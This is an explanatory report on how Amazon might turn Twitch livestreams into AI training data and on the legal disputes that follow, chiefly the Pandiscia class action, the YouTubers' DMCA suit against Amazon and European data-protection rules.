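How much losing a streamer's video would matter to Amazon depends on what it would use the video for. Amazon has not published how it uses Twitch content, but its researchers have described how they turned YouTube videos into training material, and other companies have trained AI on recordings of people playing games. This work gives a fairly good idea of what Amazon could do with a stream.

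### How a stream becomes training data

Suppose Ana plays a game for two hours with a camera on her face while viewers talk in her chat. Most models can't process two hours of video at once, and the recording has no labels describing what happens in it, so an engineer has to cut it up and add descriptions.

For *VidLA* (Rizve, Fei and colleagues, 2024), a team at Amazon used a language model to add punctuation to each video's automatic subtitles, then split the video where sentences ended. They did this for three clip lengths, averaging about 13, 30 and 60 seconds. If Ana talked throughout, her stream would produce roughly 550 short clips, 240 medium ones and 120 long ones.

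Each clip then needs accompanying text. Twitch already transcribes nearly all the speech on the site, so much of this work may be done. But a transcript often describes the picture poorly, since Ana may be talking about dinner while her character fights a dragon. Rizve and colleagues, who had the same problem with YouTube, used a second AI model to describe about one frame every ten seconds and a language model to condense the descriptions into a caption. Each clip ended up with one text based on the speech and another based on the picture.

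Ana's stream also has a live chat, which software can match to the video by time. The match is approximate, because viewers see the stream a few seconds late and then need time to type. Laughter in the chat is usually a reaction to something that happened several seconds earlier.

The engineer would then filter the clips, removing waiting screens, long silences, near-duplicates and perhaps personal details such as phone numbers. After that, training can begin. What the model learns depends on which part of the material it has to predict:

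| What the model receives | What it has to predict | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's voice | The words she said | Captions |
| The words | The sound of someone speaking them | Synthetic voices |
| A caption | The matching video | A video generator |
| A picture of the game | The buttons the player pressed | An AI agent that plays games |
| A picture of the game and the buttons pressed | The next picture | A "world model", which simulates the game |
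| The stream and the chat so far | The next chat message | A chatbot that reacts to video |

### The YouTube videos in VidLA

Rizve and colleagues started with 20 million YouTube videos from a research collection called YT-Temporal-1B. They produced about 800 million clips, but these overlap heavily because the team cut the same videos into three sets of clips, each with a different clip length. Multiplying the number of clips in each set by their average length gives 1.7 to 1.8 million hours per set.

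They used the clips to train a model that matches videos with text, which is useful for search. The model doesn't generate anything, so Twitch's opt-out wouldn't stop Amazon from training a similar model on streams.

The paper came out in March 2024, nine months before Amazon launched its video generator, Nova Reel. It shows that Amazon had the people and software to process video on this scale at about the time Mike Minton talked about prototyping with Twitch content. But it doesn't show that the YouTube clips went into Nova Reel, or that Amazon did the same with Twitch streams.

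### Captions and voices

Twitch gives speech-to-text as an example of training. Amazon has a good reason to want streams for this, because streamers interrupt each other, shout and talk over the game, and this kind of audio is still hard for speech models to transcribe.

Engineers measure such models by their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In December 2025, Amazon published results for Nova 2 Sonic, a model that responds to speech with speech. Its error rate was 6.5% on Common Voice, a collection of mostly read-aloud sentences, but 29.7% on recordings of meetings. The first version of Sonic had an error rate of 37.8% on the meetings.

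Twitch streams would give a model many examples of messy speech. However, automatic transcripts contain mistakes, and a model trained on them would learn some of these. Amazon would probably need people to correct at least a sample of the transcripts.

The same recordings could help a model speak more naturally by teaching it how people pause, laugh and interrupt, though it wouldn't necessarily sound like Ana. Amazon restricted the first Sonic to preset voices and tested whether it drifted into imitating others. *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, published by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that a May 2026 update cut "speaker drift" by 52% on an internal set of customer-service data. These measures make an accidental copy of a streamer's voice less likely, but they don't help a streamer who objects to improving synthetic voices at all.

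### Why gameplay is valuable

Game recordings show people making decisions and the results a moment later, which makes them useful for training agents (AI systems that act rather than only answer questions). But most recordings show what happened in the game without showing which buttons the player pressed.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), a team led from the chipmaker Nvidia, got around this in *NitroGen* by collecting 71,000 hours of public video from 818 creators. In these videos, players display a picture of their controller that lights up as they press its buttons. The team's software found the controller in each video, and a model they had trained read the buttons and joysticks from it. In tests against recordings with known inputs, the model read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames.

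The team then dropped every section in which the player did nothing at least half the time, because they had found that a model trained on everything predicted inaction too often. This left 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They also covered up the on-screen controller in the remaining video so that the model couldn't read the player's inputs from it.

The finished model, NitroGen, could complete some tasks in very different kinds of games. To measure how much the videos had helped, the team ran a test on each of two games. They left the game out of the training, gave NitroGen a limited amount of practice on it, and compared it with an identical model that had the same practice but had not been trained on the other videos. NitroGen completed 10% more tasks on average when they varied the amount of practice, and up to 52% more on some kinds of task when practice was limited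 to 30 hours. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement could mean going from 50 tasks in a hundred to 55.

Magne and colleagues reported that the training worked even though many frames contained livestream chats and requests to subscribe. Amazon could therefore use ordinary streams without removing these elements. Few streamers display their controllers, but engineers can train a model to guess which buttons the player pressed from the movement on the screen.

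Other companies want game recordings too. General Intuition, which spun out of the game-clip service Medal in 2025, trains agents on clips that Medal's users recorded of their own play. Such recordings may also be useful in robotics, since an agent that learns to move through a simulated building learns something relevant to a robot. Magne and colleagues adapted NitroGen's design from GR00T N1, an Nvidia model for robots.

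There is no public evidence that Amazon is training a game-playing agent on Twitch streams. If it were, Twitch's opt-out might not apply, because the agent would produce button presses rather than text, audio, images or video. The opt-out would cover a world model, which generates images of the game.

### How much video Twitch has

A channel that streams nonstop for a year broadcasts 8,760 hours. Five such channels would produce 43,800 hours, slightly more than NitroGen's training set. About 205 would match the 1.8 million hours of YouTube video in VidLA.

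A deliberately low estimate for the whole site assumes 3.2 million monthly streamers, the lower of the two figures PPC Land reported, each streaming for one hour a month. They would produce 38.4 million hours a year, equivalent to about 4,400 channels being live at all times. That is 960 times as much video as NitroGen's training set and about 21 times as much as VidLA's. The real total is probably several times higher, because many people stream for much longer than an hour a month.

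Amazon probably couldn't train on all of this, because it would have to copy the recordings before Twitch deletes them. Much of the video is also repetitive, because thousands of people play the same few games.

Amazon may not need most streamers to take part. NitroGen's videos came from only 818 people. If 99% of Twitch's 3.2 million monthly streamers opted out, 32,000 would remain, or 39 times as many. Even under an opt-in rule, enough people might join for a project of that size. If they agreed at the 0.16% rate from the German cookie experiment, that would be about 5,100 streamers, though many might stream very little.

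A speech model needs a wider range of voices and languages, and a general video generator needs a wider range of scenes, so opting streamers in by default probably matters more for those models. But Minton's prediction that nobody would opt in doesn't show that Amazon needs everyone opted in. For some kinds of research, Amazon could instead pay a few thousand willing streamers.

### What Amazon publishes about its data

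Twitch's Privacy Notice links to an Amazon page, AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*. The April 2026 version covers data that AWS "and its affiliates" use to develop generative AI. It lists licensed and proprietary datasets, synthetic data (made by other AI models), open-source datasets and public material, including pages copied from the web. The data may include audio, video, copyrighted work and personal information. AWS says it has been collecting data since before 2022.

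Amazon gives much the same list of data sources for individual models. AWS's July 2025 information sheet, *Amazon Nova Reel*, describes training on captioned videos and lists the sources as licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets and public data. Amazon's report on the first Sonic model lists licensed, proprietary and public data.

None of these documents names Twitch. Nor do the Nova 2 report and the VidLA paper's description of its data.

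However, the categories are too broad to show whether Amazon used Twitch streams, or how many. Streams could count as proprietary data because Amazon owns Twitch, and the class action puts them in that category. They could also count as licensed data because streamers license them to Twitch, or as public data if anyone can watch them.

More recent documents contain less information about training data. Amazon's December 2025 report on the four Nova 2 models gives detailed test results but has no section on that data. AIAL, a research group that grades AI companies' public summaries of their training data, reported in *Amazon Nova 2* that it found no summary for these models.

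The most specific information comes from the *Amazon Transparency Report* by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University. CRFM scored Amazon on a long list of questions about its Nova models and gave it credit for three of the twenty about data. One question was which Amazon products supplied usage data for training, and the recorded answer was that "Amazon does not disclose this information publicly."

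Another of Amazon's answers is only weak evidence against the use of Twitch. CRFM asked how Amazon acquired its data and offered "existing products and services" as one possibility. Amazon listed licensing, web crawling, synthetic data and human annotation, but not its own products. This list may be incomplete, because the same answer mentions "proprietary data" without explaining where it comes from, and elsewhere in the report Amazon states that it keeps people's conversations on its Nova website to improve its services, including AI models.

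Amazon treats its business customers differently from streamers. AWS promises not to use customers' inputs or outputs to train the models on Bedrock, its cloud service, and customers don't have to opt out to get this protection. Amazon presumably offers it because companies would otherwise refuse to send confidential material to Bedrock, whereas most of what streamers make is already public.

### The end of Nova Reel

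Nova Reel, the Amazon model that critics of the Twitch setting mention most, is no longer available to customers. Its first version made silent videos of up to six seconds, and its second made them up to two minutes long. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 30 July 2026 Amazon had begun winding down most of its Nova models, including Reel and the image generator Canvas. Twitch introduced the training setting on 12 August. Reel reached end of life on 30 September, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*.

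Amazon moved its resources to a new group called Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel, who joined when Amazon took over the robotics startup Covariant in 2024. Amazon (2026) announced the group's new model, Ergo, on 1 December. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Ergo is very large, with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that Amazon built it to write software and carry out long tasks. Amazon classifies it as a text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amazon could in principle have trained it on Twitch stream transcripts or chat, but gaming conversation is not an obvious choice for a model that writes software.

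This makes it harder to tell what Amazon wants the streams for. Speech is the most plausible current use, since Amazon updated Nova 2 Sonic as recently as May and Constantin does not list it among the models being retired. AWS's *Nova Sonic* gives 14 September 2026 as the end date for the first version only. Amazon may be planning an unannounced video model or agent. Or it may have wanted permission to use the streams before deciding what to do with them, which would fit Mary Kish's remark that there were too many possible uses to list.

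### Removing a stream from a trained model

Suppose Amazon trains a model for 60 days and uses clips from Ana's stream on day ten. Her clips change the model's numbers slightly, and the next 50 days of training on other people's clips build on those changed numbers. Even if Amazon had recorded the change from Ana's clips, subtracting it at the end wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without them, because all the later changes depended on it.

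If Amazon had saved a copy of the model on day nine, it could restart from there without Ana's stream, but it would still have to repeat 51 days of training. Doing this for every streamer who changed their mind would be extremely expensive, so a company would normally collect the requests and leave all the withdrawn material out of its next model. Roblox promised its developers something like this, and Twitch's wording about "future training" allows the same approach.

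Engineers can also prepare for withdrawals before training. They might divide the data into 20 groups, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. If Ana withdraws her stream and it is in only one group, they have to retrain only that group's model. But each model learns from a twentieth of the data, so the combination usually performs worse than a single model trained on everything.

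A cheaper approach is machine unlearning, in which engineers adjust a finished model to make it worse at the unwanted material while trying to preserve its other abilities. This can stop a model from reciting a particular text, but as of 2026 it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from a large model. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed text after a little more training, which suggests that the model still contained the text and had only stopped producing it.

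Unlearning also works best on something specific, such as a celebrity's face. Ana's stream would probably have made a general video model slightly better at generating game menus and people wearing headsets, but thousands of other streams would have improved it in the same ways. Removing her contribution would barely change what the model can do, and checking that it had been removed would be very hard.

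Companies can instead block certain outputs. AWS added safeguards to Nova Reel to deter customers from making videos of public figures. A filter like this could protect a famous streamer from imitation, but it removes nothing from the model, and most streamers aren't famous enough to be covered.

Amazon would have even less control over a model it had given away. It released Ergo with open weights, which anyone can download. If Amazon did the same with a model trained on streams, it could later publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make people delete the copies they already had.

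### Can a streamer find out?

Amazon told Stanford CRFM that no third party has direct access to the data behind its Nova models. Outsiders therefore can't search that data for a particular stream, and a streamer who wants to know whether their streams were used would have to test the models instead.

Models tend to predict material they trained on slightly better than similar material they did not train on, and the usual test relies on this difference. Ana would compare how well the model predicts her recording with how well it predicts others. If it did much better on hers, Amazon probably trained the model on it.

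This test is rarely conclusive for a very large model. The model may have been trained on each clip only once, among hundreds of millions of others, which leaves little trace. AWS also removes repeated material, partly so that its models won't reproduce specific content, and this makes the trace fainter. Ana would need comparison recordings that Amazon definitely didn't use, with the same game and a similar voice. Otherwise, she might only be measuring how common her game is. She would also need the model's exact prediction errors, but Nova Reel gave its customers only finished videos.

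Looking for familiar details in those videos wouldn't have helped much either. Nova Reel produced no sound, and AWS warned customers not to expect readable text on screen, so neither Ana's voice nor her username would have appeared. A video of a game with a face in the corner and a chat beside it would have suggested that the model had learned from livestreams, but it wouldn't have shown whose streams they were or whether they came from Twitch. Viewers copy clips to YouTube and other sites, where Amazon or anyone else could have found them.

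A streamer could prepare a better test for future models by choosing a nonsense sentence at random from a long list and repeating it in many of her streams. Later, she could check whether a model assigns that sentence a higher probability than the others on the list. Because she chose it at random, a large difference would be hard to explain by chance. She would have to repeat the sentence often enough for the model to memorize it, and she would need access to the model's probabilities, which an open-weights model provides. To rule out other sources, she could say it only in streams restricted to her subscribers, though one of them might still upload a copy.

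Amazon could settle the matter far more easily by searching its training files for Ana's channel, if it recorded where each clip came from.

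## The class action, and the law in Europe

A court could order Amazon to make that search. The streamer Warren Pandiscia sued Twitch and Amazon on 20 August 2026 in the San Francisco division of the federal court for Northern California (*Pandiscia v. Twitch and Amazon*, number 3:26-cv-08721). He can demand the companies' training records if a judge first rules that his claims could succeed, assuming the facts he alleges are true. His lawyers drew the 37-page complaint mainly from Twitch's documents, executives' public remarks and Amazon's publications, so it adds legal arguments to the dispute but little new evidence.

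### The plaintiff and the proposed class

Pandiscia lives in Connecticut and streams LEGO builds and video games. According to The Next Web, he says he has spent tens of thousands of dollars on equipment, props and subscriptions, and he turned the training setting off when he learned about it. He has just over 900 followers. That makes him much closer to an ordinary Twitch streamer than Kai Cenat is, which helps his request to represent millions of people.

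He wants to represent all content creators on Twitch "whose content was used to train Amazon's AI products without consent". The definition has no start date and no geographic limit. Only Amazon knows whose content it used, and the two sides will probably disagree most about whether streamers consented. If Amazon won on consent, nobody would belong to the class, so the ruling would not stop other streamers from suing. Judges often reject definitions like this, but lawyers can usually fix them, here perhaps by including everyone who streamed between two dates.

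The standard contract helps his case because streamers accept the same Terms of Service, so one ruling on their meaning could apply to nearly all of them. PPC Land noted that the Terms also put disputes with users anywhere in the country under California law and in a San Francisco court. Stars who negotiated their own contracts with Twitch might need separate treatment.

### What Pandiscia can show

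The best-supported facts are those Twitch published itself. Anyone can compare the Terms and the Privacy Notice before and after 12 August, and ConductAtlas copied the old licence months before the lawsuit. Pandiscia also quotes Mike Minton's remarks from 2024 and from the Patch Notes stream, which reporters covered independently.

He has no comparable evidence that Amazon used Twitch content in Nova Reel. He alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but can't show from their client's own knowledge. US courts accept such allegations, especially when the other side holds the records. He argues that the "proprietary" data Amazon lists among Nova Reel's sources presumably includes Twitch's recordings. But Amazon also owns a film studio, so it had other video of its own. The Next Web pointed out that Pandiscia doesn't claim that any AI model reproduced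 his work.

Minton's 2024 answer is much better evidence that Amazon used some Twitch content for some model. It doesn't show that Amazon used Pandiscia's content, and he can sue only over harm to himself. His 1,000 hours are a tiny part of what people have broadcast on Twitch in ten years, so engineers who took a sample for a prototype could easily have missed them. A judge may still let the case continue, because at this stage Pandiscia needs only a plausible claim, not proof.

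PPC Land also found some careless drafting. The complaint describes Twitch as a Delaware company in one paragraph and a California company in another, and calls it "Twitch Integrated, Inc." in a heading. His lawyers can easily correct these mistakes.

### The four claims

| Claim | Against | What Pandiscia must prove | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | Twitch and Amazon | The companies broke a written promise to him, and he lost something as a result | The licence already allowed training |
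| Breach of implied contract | Twitch | Twitch's conduct amounted to a promise to use streams only in the ways it had disclosed, and it broke that promise | The written Terms already cover the subject |
| Unjust enrichment | Twitch and Amazon | The companies gained something from his content that it would be unfair for them to keep | The written Terms already cover the subject |
| Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law | Twitch and Amazon | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice cost him money or property | He lost no money |

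Pandiscia's express contract claim relies on the old licence's reference to monetizing Twitch. It also relies on the Privacy Notice, in which Twitch promised to keep protecting information it had already collected and to notify people before sharing it with third parties. These promises may be more useful to him than the licence, because he could show that Twitch broke them without showing that the licence excluded AI training.

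It is less clear how Amazon could have broken a contract between Twitch and its users. Pandiscia would have to show that the contract bound Amazon too, perhaps because Twitch acted on Amazon's behalf. But elsewhere in the complaint, his lawyers argue that Amazon is a separate company and an outsider to what streamers and viewers say to each other. Making both arguments is awkward, though they don't strictly contradict each other.

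The implied contract and unjust enrichment claims are mostly there in case the written contract doesn't support Pandiscia's case. Courts are reluctant to infer an agreement on a subject that a written one already covers. Finet's *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content* describes the implied contract as an understanding that Twitch would not copy streams on a large scale for undisclosed commercial purposes. Pandiscia's lawyers cite Twitch's rules against scraping, which they say led streamers to believe that bulk copying was forbidden. But those rules restrict Twitch's users, and a reader wouldn't normally take them as limits on Twitch.

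Minton's first answer helps Pandiscia prove that the companies knew what they were doing, but it may also help Twitch argue that he sued too late. California generally gives people four years to sue over a written contract but only two over an unwritten one, and Minton spoke in spring 2024, more than two years before Pandiscia sued. Pandiscia's lawyers argue that the period should start only when streamers could have found out. Twitch can reply that Minton was speaking at a public event and that The Information reported his answer, although few streamers are likely to have seen the report.

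### Does the new licence show that the old one was too narrow?

Pandiscia's main argument is that Twitch would not have widened the licence on 12 August if the old one had already covered Amazon's models. The Next Web quotes his lawyers saying the amendments "are themselves evidence" that the old licence did not. The lawyers also argue that the opt-out would be pointless if Amazon already had the right to train on everyone's content.

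But companies often rewrite contracts to remove doubt about rights they believe they already have. A lawyer who expected a lawsuit would probably advise it. The opt-out is even weaker evidence, because companies offer customers many choices that no contract requires.

A federal appeals court in Chicago considered a similar argument in *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007). A customer wanted to use State Farm's later, clearer policy to show what the earlier one had meant. The court refused, reasoning that companies would avoid clarifying their contracts if the changes could be used against them. That decision doesn't bind a California court, and judges disagree about how far the rule of evidence behind it applies to contracts.

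Pandiscia could have a stronger argument by relying on the old sentence alone. Twitch wrote it, and under California law, courts should interpret wording that remains unclear against the party that caused the uncertainty. It is hard to see why Twitch included the reference to monetizing Twitch if it had no limiting effect. Twitch would answer that the sentence doesn't contain the word "only". Finet expects the companies to argue more generally that streamers consented through the Terms.

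Winning on the old wording would not resolve claims about the period after 12 August, when the wider licence applied. For that period, Pandiscia can draw some support from *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007). The federal appeals court for the western states held that a telephone company couldn't change a customer's contract merely by posting new terms online, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. Pandiscia says Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up about the setting. If Twitch also gave no direct notice of the new Terms, the old licence might still apply to streamers who never heard of the change. Streamers who knew about the new Terms and kept broadcasting would have a weaker case.

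### The wiretapping argument

Pandiscia's lawyers also accuse the companies of something close to wiretapping. California's Invasion of Privacy Act bars outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part. The lawyers describe how video travels from a streamer's computer to Twitch and how chat passes through Twitch's servers, and argue that Amazon, as an outsider, captures both before they reach the audience.

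According to Insider Gaming, Pandiscia argues that the companies' systems are "incapable of obtaining" consent from everyone whose messages they capture. The chat rule is a good example for this argument, since Ben's setting covers what Ana types in his chat and nobody asks for her consent.

However, the account of Twitch's servers shows only that Twitch receives the messages, which it must do to deliver them, and not that Amazon copies them in transit. Amazon could train just as well on recordings and chat logs that Twitch had stored, and copying a stored file is harder to describe as interception. The companies can also point out that people in a public chat expect strangers to read what they write.

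Pandiscia cites the wiretapping law and privacy rights in California's constitution to argue that the companies' conduct was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law, but he doesn't sue under the wiretapping law directly. PPC Land noted that he therefore isn't seeking that law's damages of $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 3.2 million monthly streamers would come to $16 billion, so Amazon has a strong reason to watch for an amended complaint that adds the claim.

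### Why there is no copyright claim

Streamers own the copyright in their original work as soon as they record it. But the owner of an American work normally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and Pandiscia's lawyers write that Twitch streams "are not registered". Pandiscia could still register his recordings and then seek compensation for his actual losses, although PPC Land concluded that the lack of registration rules out copyright claims. He generally couldn't get the much larger fixed damages that the law offers owners who registered in time.

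Those damages matter a great deal in a class action. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over pirated books. The settlement covered only registered books. Hardly any streamer has registered years of broadcasts, so a class of streamers limited to registered work would be very small.

Amazon would also defend a copyright claim by arguing fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two judges of the court where Pandiscia sued accepted that defence for training language models on books. One of them stressed that authors with better evidence of harm to the market for their books might win. A contract claim appears to avoid the fair use question, because a company can promise not to do something the law would otherwise allow.

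### Can copyright law block the other claims?

Copyright law may still apply to Pandiscia's lawsuit, even though it avoids a copyright claim. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that cover the same kind of work and protect essentially the same rights, such as the right to stop others from copying it, even if the work is unregistered. Congress wanted a single national set of rules and limits.

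In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in the same court, the social network X sued a company that copied and sold X users' public posts. Judge William Alsup threw out the claims about copying and selling. X's users owned the posts, and X had only a licence to them. Alsup found that X was trying to use state law to build a private copyright system, which would let it forbid copying that federal law might permit.

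Unlike X, streamers own most of what they want to protect, which removes one of Alsup's objections but strengthens another. Because streamers can register their work and bring a federal copyright case, a judge may ask why they should be able to avoid the registration requirement and the fair use defense by calling the same complaint unjust enrichment.

Pandiscia's unjust enrichment claim is therefore the most vulnerable. If his complaint is only that Amazon copied his videos and profited, copyright law already covers it. The Unfair Competition Law claim has a similar problem. In July 2024, another judge of the same court dismissed authors' claim against OpenAI under that law for this reason. His privacy arguments are safer, since copyright law doesn't regulate wiretapping.

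The outcome of his contract claims is uncertain. The federal appeals court that covers California has allowed some contract claims to continue when the promise involved more than a right to stop copying. In *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011), it let a man sue over an implied promise to pay him for his idea for a television show. Twitch's promise to give notice before sharing personal information is also an extra obligation, but a promise not to use videos outside the licence is much closer to copyright itself.

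Other creators have tried to avoid relying on copyright law in this way. *Status of all 28 copyright lawsuits plus 1 new state law suit* (2024), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists *Millette v. OpenAI*, a suit without a copyright claim, filed in August 2024 over AI training on YouTube videos.

### Who owns the picture of a game?

Streamers usually own their commentary and camera footage, but much of a gaming stream belongs to the game's publisher or developer, including the characters, artwork and often the music. Publishers generally tolerate streaming because it advertises their games, and many have published rules that allow it. Permission to stream a game doesn't necessarily cover training a video generator on it.

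A streamer can't give Twitch rights that a game's publisher never gave the streamer. Amazon could therefore defeat Pandiscia and still face a claim from a publisher. Amazon might also argue that streamers deserve only part of any payment, because much of what a model learns from gameplay comes from the game. Courts haven't settled how to divide the rights. Pandiscia's LEGO videos avoid much of this problem, but most channels show games.

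The same difficulty arises when streamers watch other people's videos on air. Law360's *Streamer's 'Lazy Reaction' Video May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported in June 2026 that a California judge was inclined to dismiss a case over a Twitch user's live reaction to a documentary. The judge thought the user's criticism, commentary and mockery made the reaction fair use. That reasoning would protect the streamer, but Amazon wouldn't be commenting on the documentary, so it would need its own justification for copying the film into a training set.

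### What the streams are worth

Pandiscia doesn't put a price on his own recordings. His lawyers cite the roughly $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays for the right to train on posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and the more than $200 million Reddit has earned from licensing data to AI companies. They argue that other companies pay tens of millions of dollars for what Twitch and Amazon got for free.

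The comparison shows that AI companies pay for material people have posted online, but not that they would pay the people who made it. Google pays Reddit, although, as Techdirt's *dmca 1201* noted, Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts. If Amazon had bought a similar licence for Twitch, it would probably have paid Twitch, its own subsidiary, and the Reddit example gives no reason to think streamers would have received a share.

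If Twitch's content were worth the same $60 million a year and all the money went to the 3.2 million people who stream each month, each would get about $19 a year. Video might be worth much more than text, or less if most of it is repetitive. Google's agreement also gives it a continuing supply of new posts, so part of the fee pays for convenient access.

The fees are more useful for the unjust enrichment claim, where a court considers what the companies gained as well as what Pandiscia lost. A licence fee that Amazon avoided would be one measure of that gain. But this is also the claim copyright law is most likely to block.

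### Deleting the data and the models

Pandiscia asks for damages, repayment of profits and court orders, but doesn't name a total. The $5 million mentioned in the complaint is the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court.

He also wants the companies to "identify, segregate, and delete" unlawfully obtained content, and to stop using models "to the extent derived from such material". Deleting stored recordings and chat logs would be manageable if Amazon kept track of their origin. The demand about models is much harder to interpret, because an order could affect the whole model or almost none of it, depending on how the judge reads "to the extent".

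US regulators have required a company to destroy models before. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed from customers' pictures. But that was a settlement with a government agency, and the models were directly connected to the photos. A judge would probably hesitate to order the withdrawal of a large general model because some of its training data came from Twitch.

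Amazon has already withdrawn Nova Reel, the only model Pandiscia names. An order to stop selling it would now achieve little, but an order to delete the stored recordings could still keep them out of Amazon's next model.

### The YouTubers' suit

In a related case, YouTube creators including Ted Entertainment, the company behind H3H3 Productions, sued Amazon in Seattle in April 2026. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses Amazon of getting past YouTube's technical protections to download videos for Nova Reel. The case is one of six that the company has filed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026). The others are against Apple, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI.

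The plaintiffs rely on a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. They can bring this claim without having registered the copyright. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, so if each of 20 million videos counted as a separate violation, the minimum would be $4 billion.

Pandiscia can't easily use the same law on digital locks, because Amazon had no lock to break at Twitch. His lawyers still seem to have borrowed from the YouTubers' complaint, since both complaints state in almost the same words that a lack of copyright registration does not make the videos valueless or leave them unprotected. In the YouTubers' Seattle case, that statement rests on the digital locks law, which protects unregistered works. Pandiscia's lawyers don't use that law, so they need contract or privacy rules to protect the videos.

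The YouTubers first tried to connect Amazon to four public collections of video links used in AI research. They could show that their own videos were in those collections, including 146 from H3H3 Productions in one called HD-VILA-100M. But they had little evidence that Amazon had used any of the four collections. In June, Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" (Varona, 2026, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*).

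In response to that motion, the plaintiffs rewrote the complaint, replacing the four collections with YT-Temporal-1B, which Amazon's researchers said they had used for VidLA. This was much stronger evidence that Amazon had handled YouTube videos, but it still wasn't evidence that the videos were used to train Nova Reel. Amazon (2026) asked the court on 28 July to dismiss the new version, arguing mainly about the law. That doesn't mean Amazon admitted the allegations, because a company can accept them for the sake of argument at this stage.

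Amazon's argument depends on the difference between seeing a work and copying it. Anyone can watch a public YouTube video for free, without a password. Amazon says YouTube's protections only make the file difficult to download, and that the law doesn't forbid getting round that kind of barrier. Congress left the matter to ordinary copyright law so that people could still make fair use of a work. Amazon accuses the YouTubers of disguising a copyright claim to avoid the fair use defence, and it could say much the same about Pandiscia.

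The YouTubers answer that viewers receive a stream but never get access to the file behind it. YouTube's player has to unscramble a changing code before the server will release the video, and other protections detect automated downloading. The YouTubers argue that each of these measures controls access to the file, even if it doesn't stop anybody from watching.

Judges have disagreed about such protections. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled that ignoring a site's robots.txt file, a request that automated programs stay away, didn't count as breaking a digital lock, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). In July 2026, another judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, but let Google try again, Techdirt reported.

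More recent rulings have favoured the people suing:

- Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) described an August decision that tests for human visitors and systems that detect bots can count as access controls, even when people can freely see the same content.
- Snap must face creators' claims that it scraped YouTube for AI training, MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported on 24 August.
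- In early October, a California judge refused to dismiss the case against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had got past at least some of YouTube's protections.
- In November, a New York judge let a similar case against the video company Runway continue, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

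These rulings don't bind Judge Jamal Whitehead, who is hearing the Amazon case, and they decide only that the claims may continue. But they make it less likely that Amazon will win at this stage by pointing out that anyone can watch YouTube.

### Where the two cases stand

No ruling on Amazon's motion in Seattle seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the motion was ready for the judge's consideration on 25 August. Hoodline's *Seattle YouTubers Claim Amazon Scraped Their Videos to Power Nova Reel* (2026) reported that Amazon told a local television station it does not comment on active litigation.

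In August, the Pandiscia case had no assigned judge, and neither company had responded in court or to Courthouse News's request for comment. There are no later reports of a response, a ruling or a second lawsuit over the Twitch setting. The companies' deadline to respond would normally have passed by December, but parties often agree to extend such deadlines, and reporters rarely cover routine filings.

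### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

European streamers can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which covers information about identifiable people, including their voices, faces and usernames. A company needs a legal basis for using such information. Consent is one such basis, but it requires a clear positive action, so a setting that Twitch turned on by default doesn't count as consent.

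A company can also rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require anyone to opt in. It must have a lawful purpose, need the information for that purpose, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. People can object for reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Meta won a case on this basis in May 2025. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest and giving weight to the facts that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. The ruling was a preliminary one in an urgent case and doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe.

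Amazon could cite the ruling in defence of Twitch's default, since most streams are public too. But Meta had notified users of its plan in its apps and by email about six weeks before training began, and it left out the accounts of people under 18. Twitch gave no such notice, according to Pandiscia, and apparently made no exception for teenagers. Hours of footage of someone's face and voice may also deserve more protection than a few written posts.

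On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on collecting data for AI training. According to PPC Land, the board concluded that consent will most likely not work as a legal basis for large-scale collection, and that people don't agree to AI training by publishing something on an open page. Amazon therefore couldn't argue that streamers consented by broadcasting in public. The conclusion that consent won't work makes most sense for companies that scrape websites and have no contact with the people whose information they take, but Twitch has an account for every streamer and could ask each of them.

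### People who chat on other channels

Twitch's rule for chat is the hardest to reconcile with the right to object. Under the GDPR, that right belongs to the person whose personal data a company uses. If Ana writes in Ben's chat, her messages are her personal data, so Ben can't exercise her right for her by choosing a setting for his channel.

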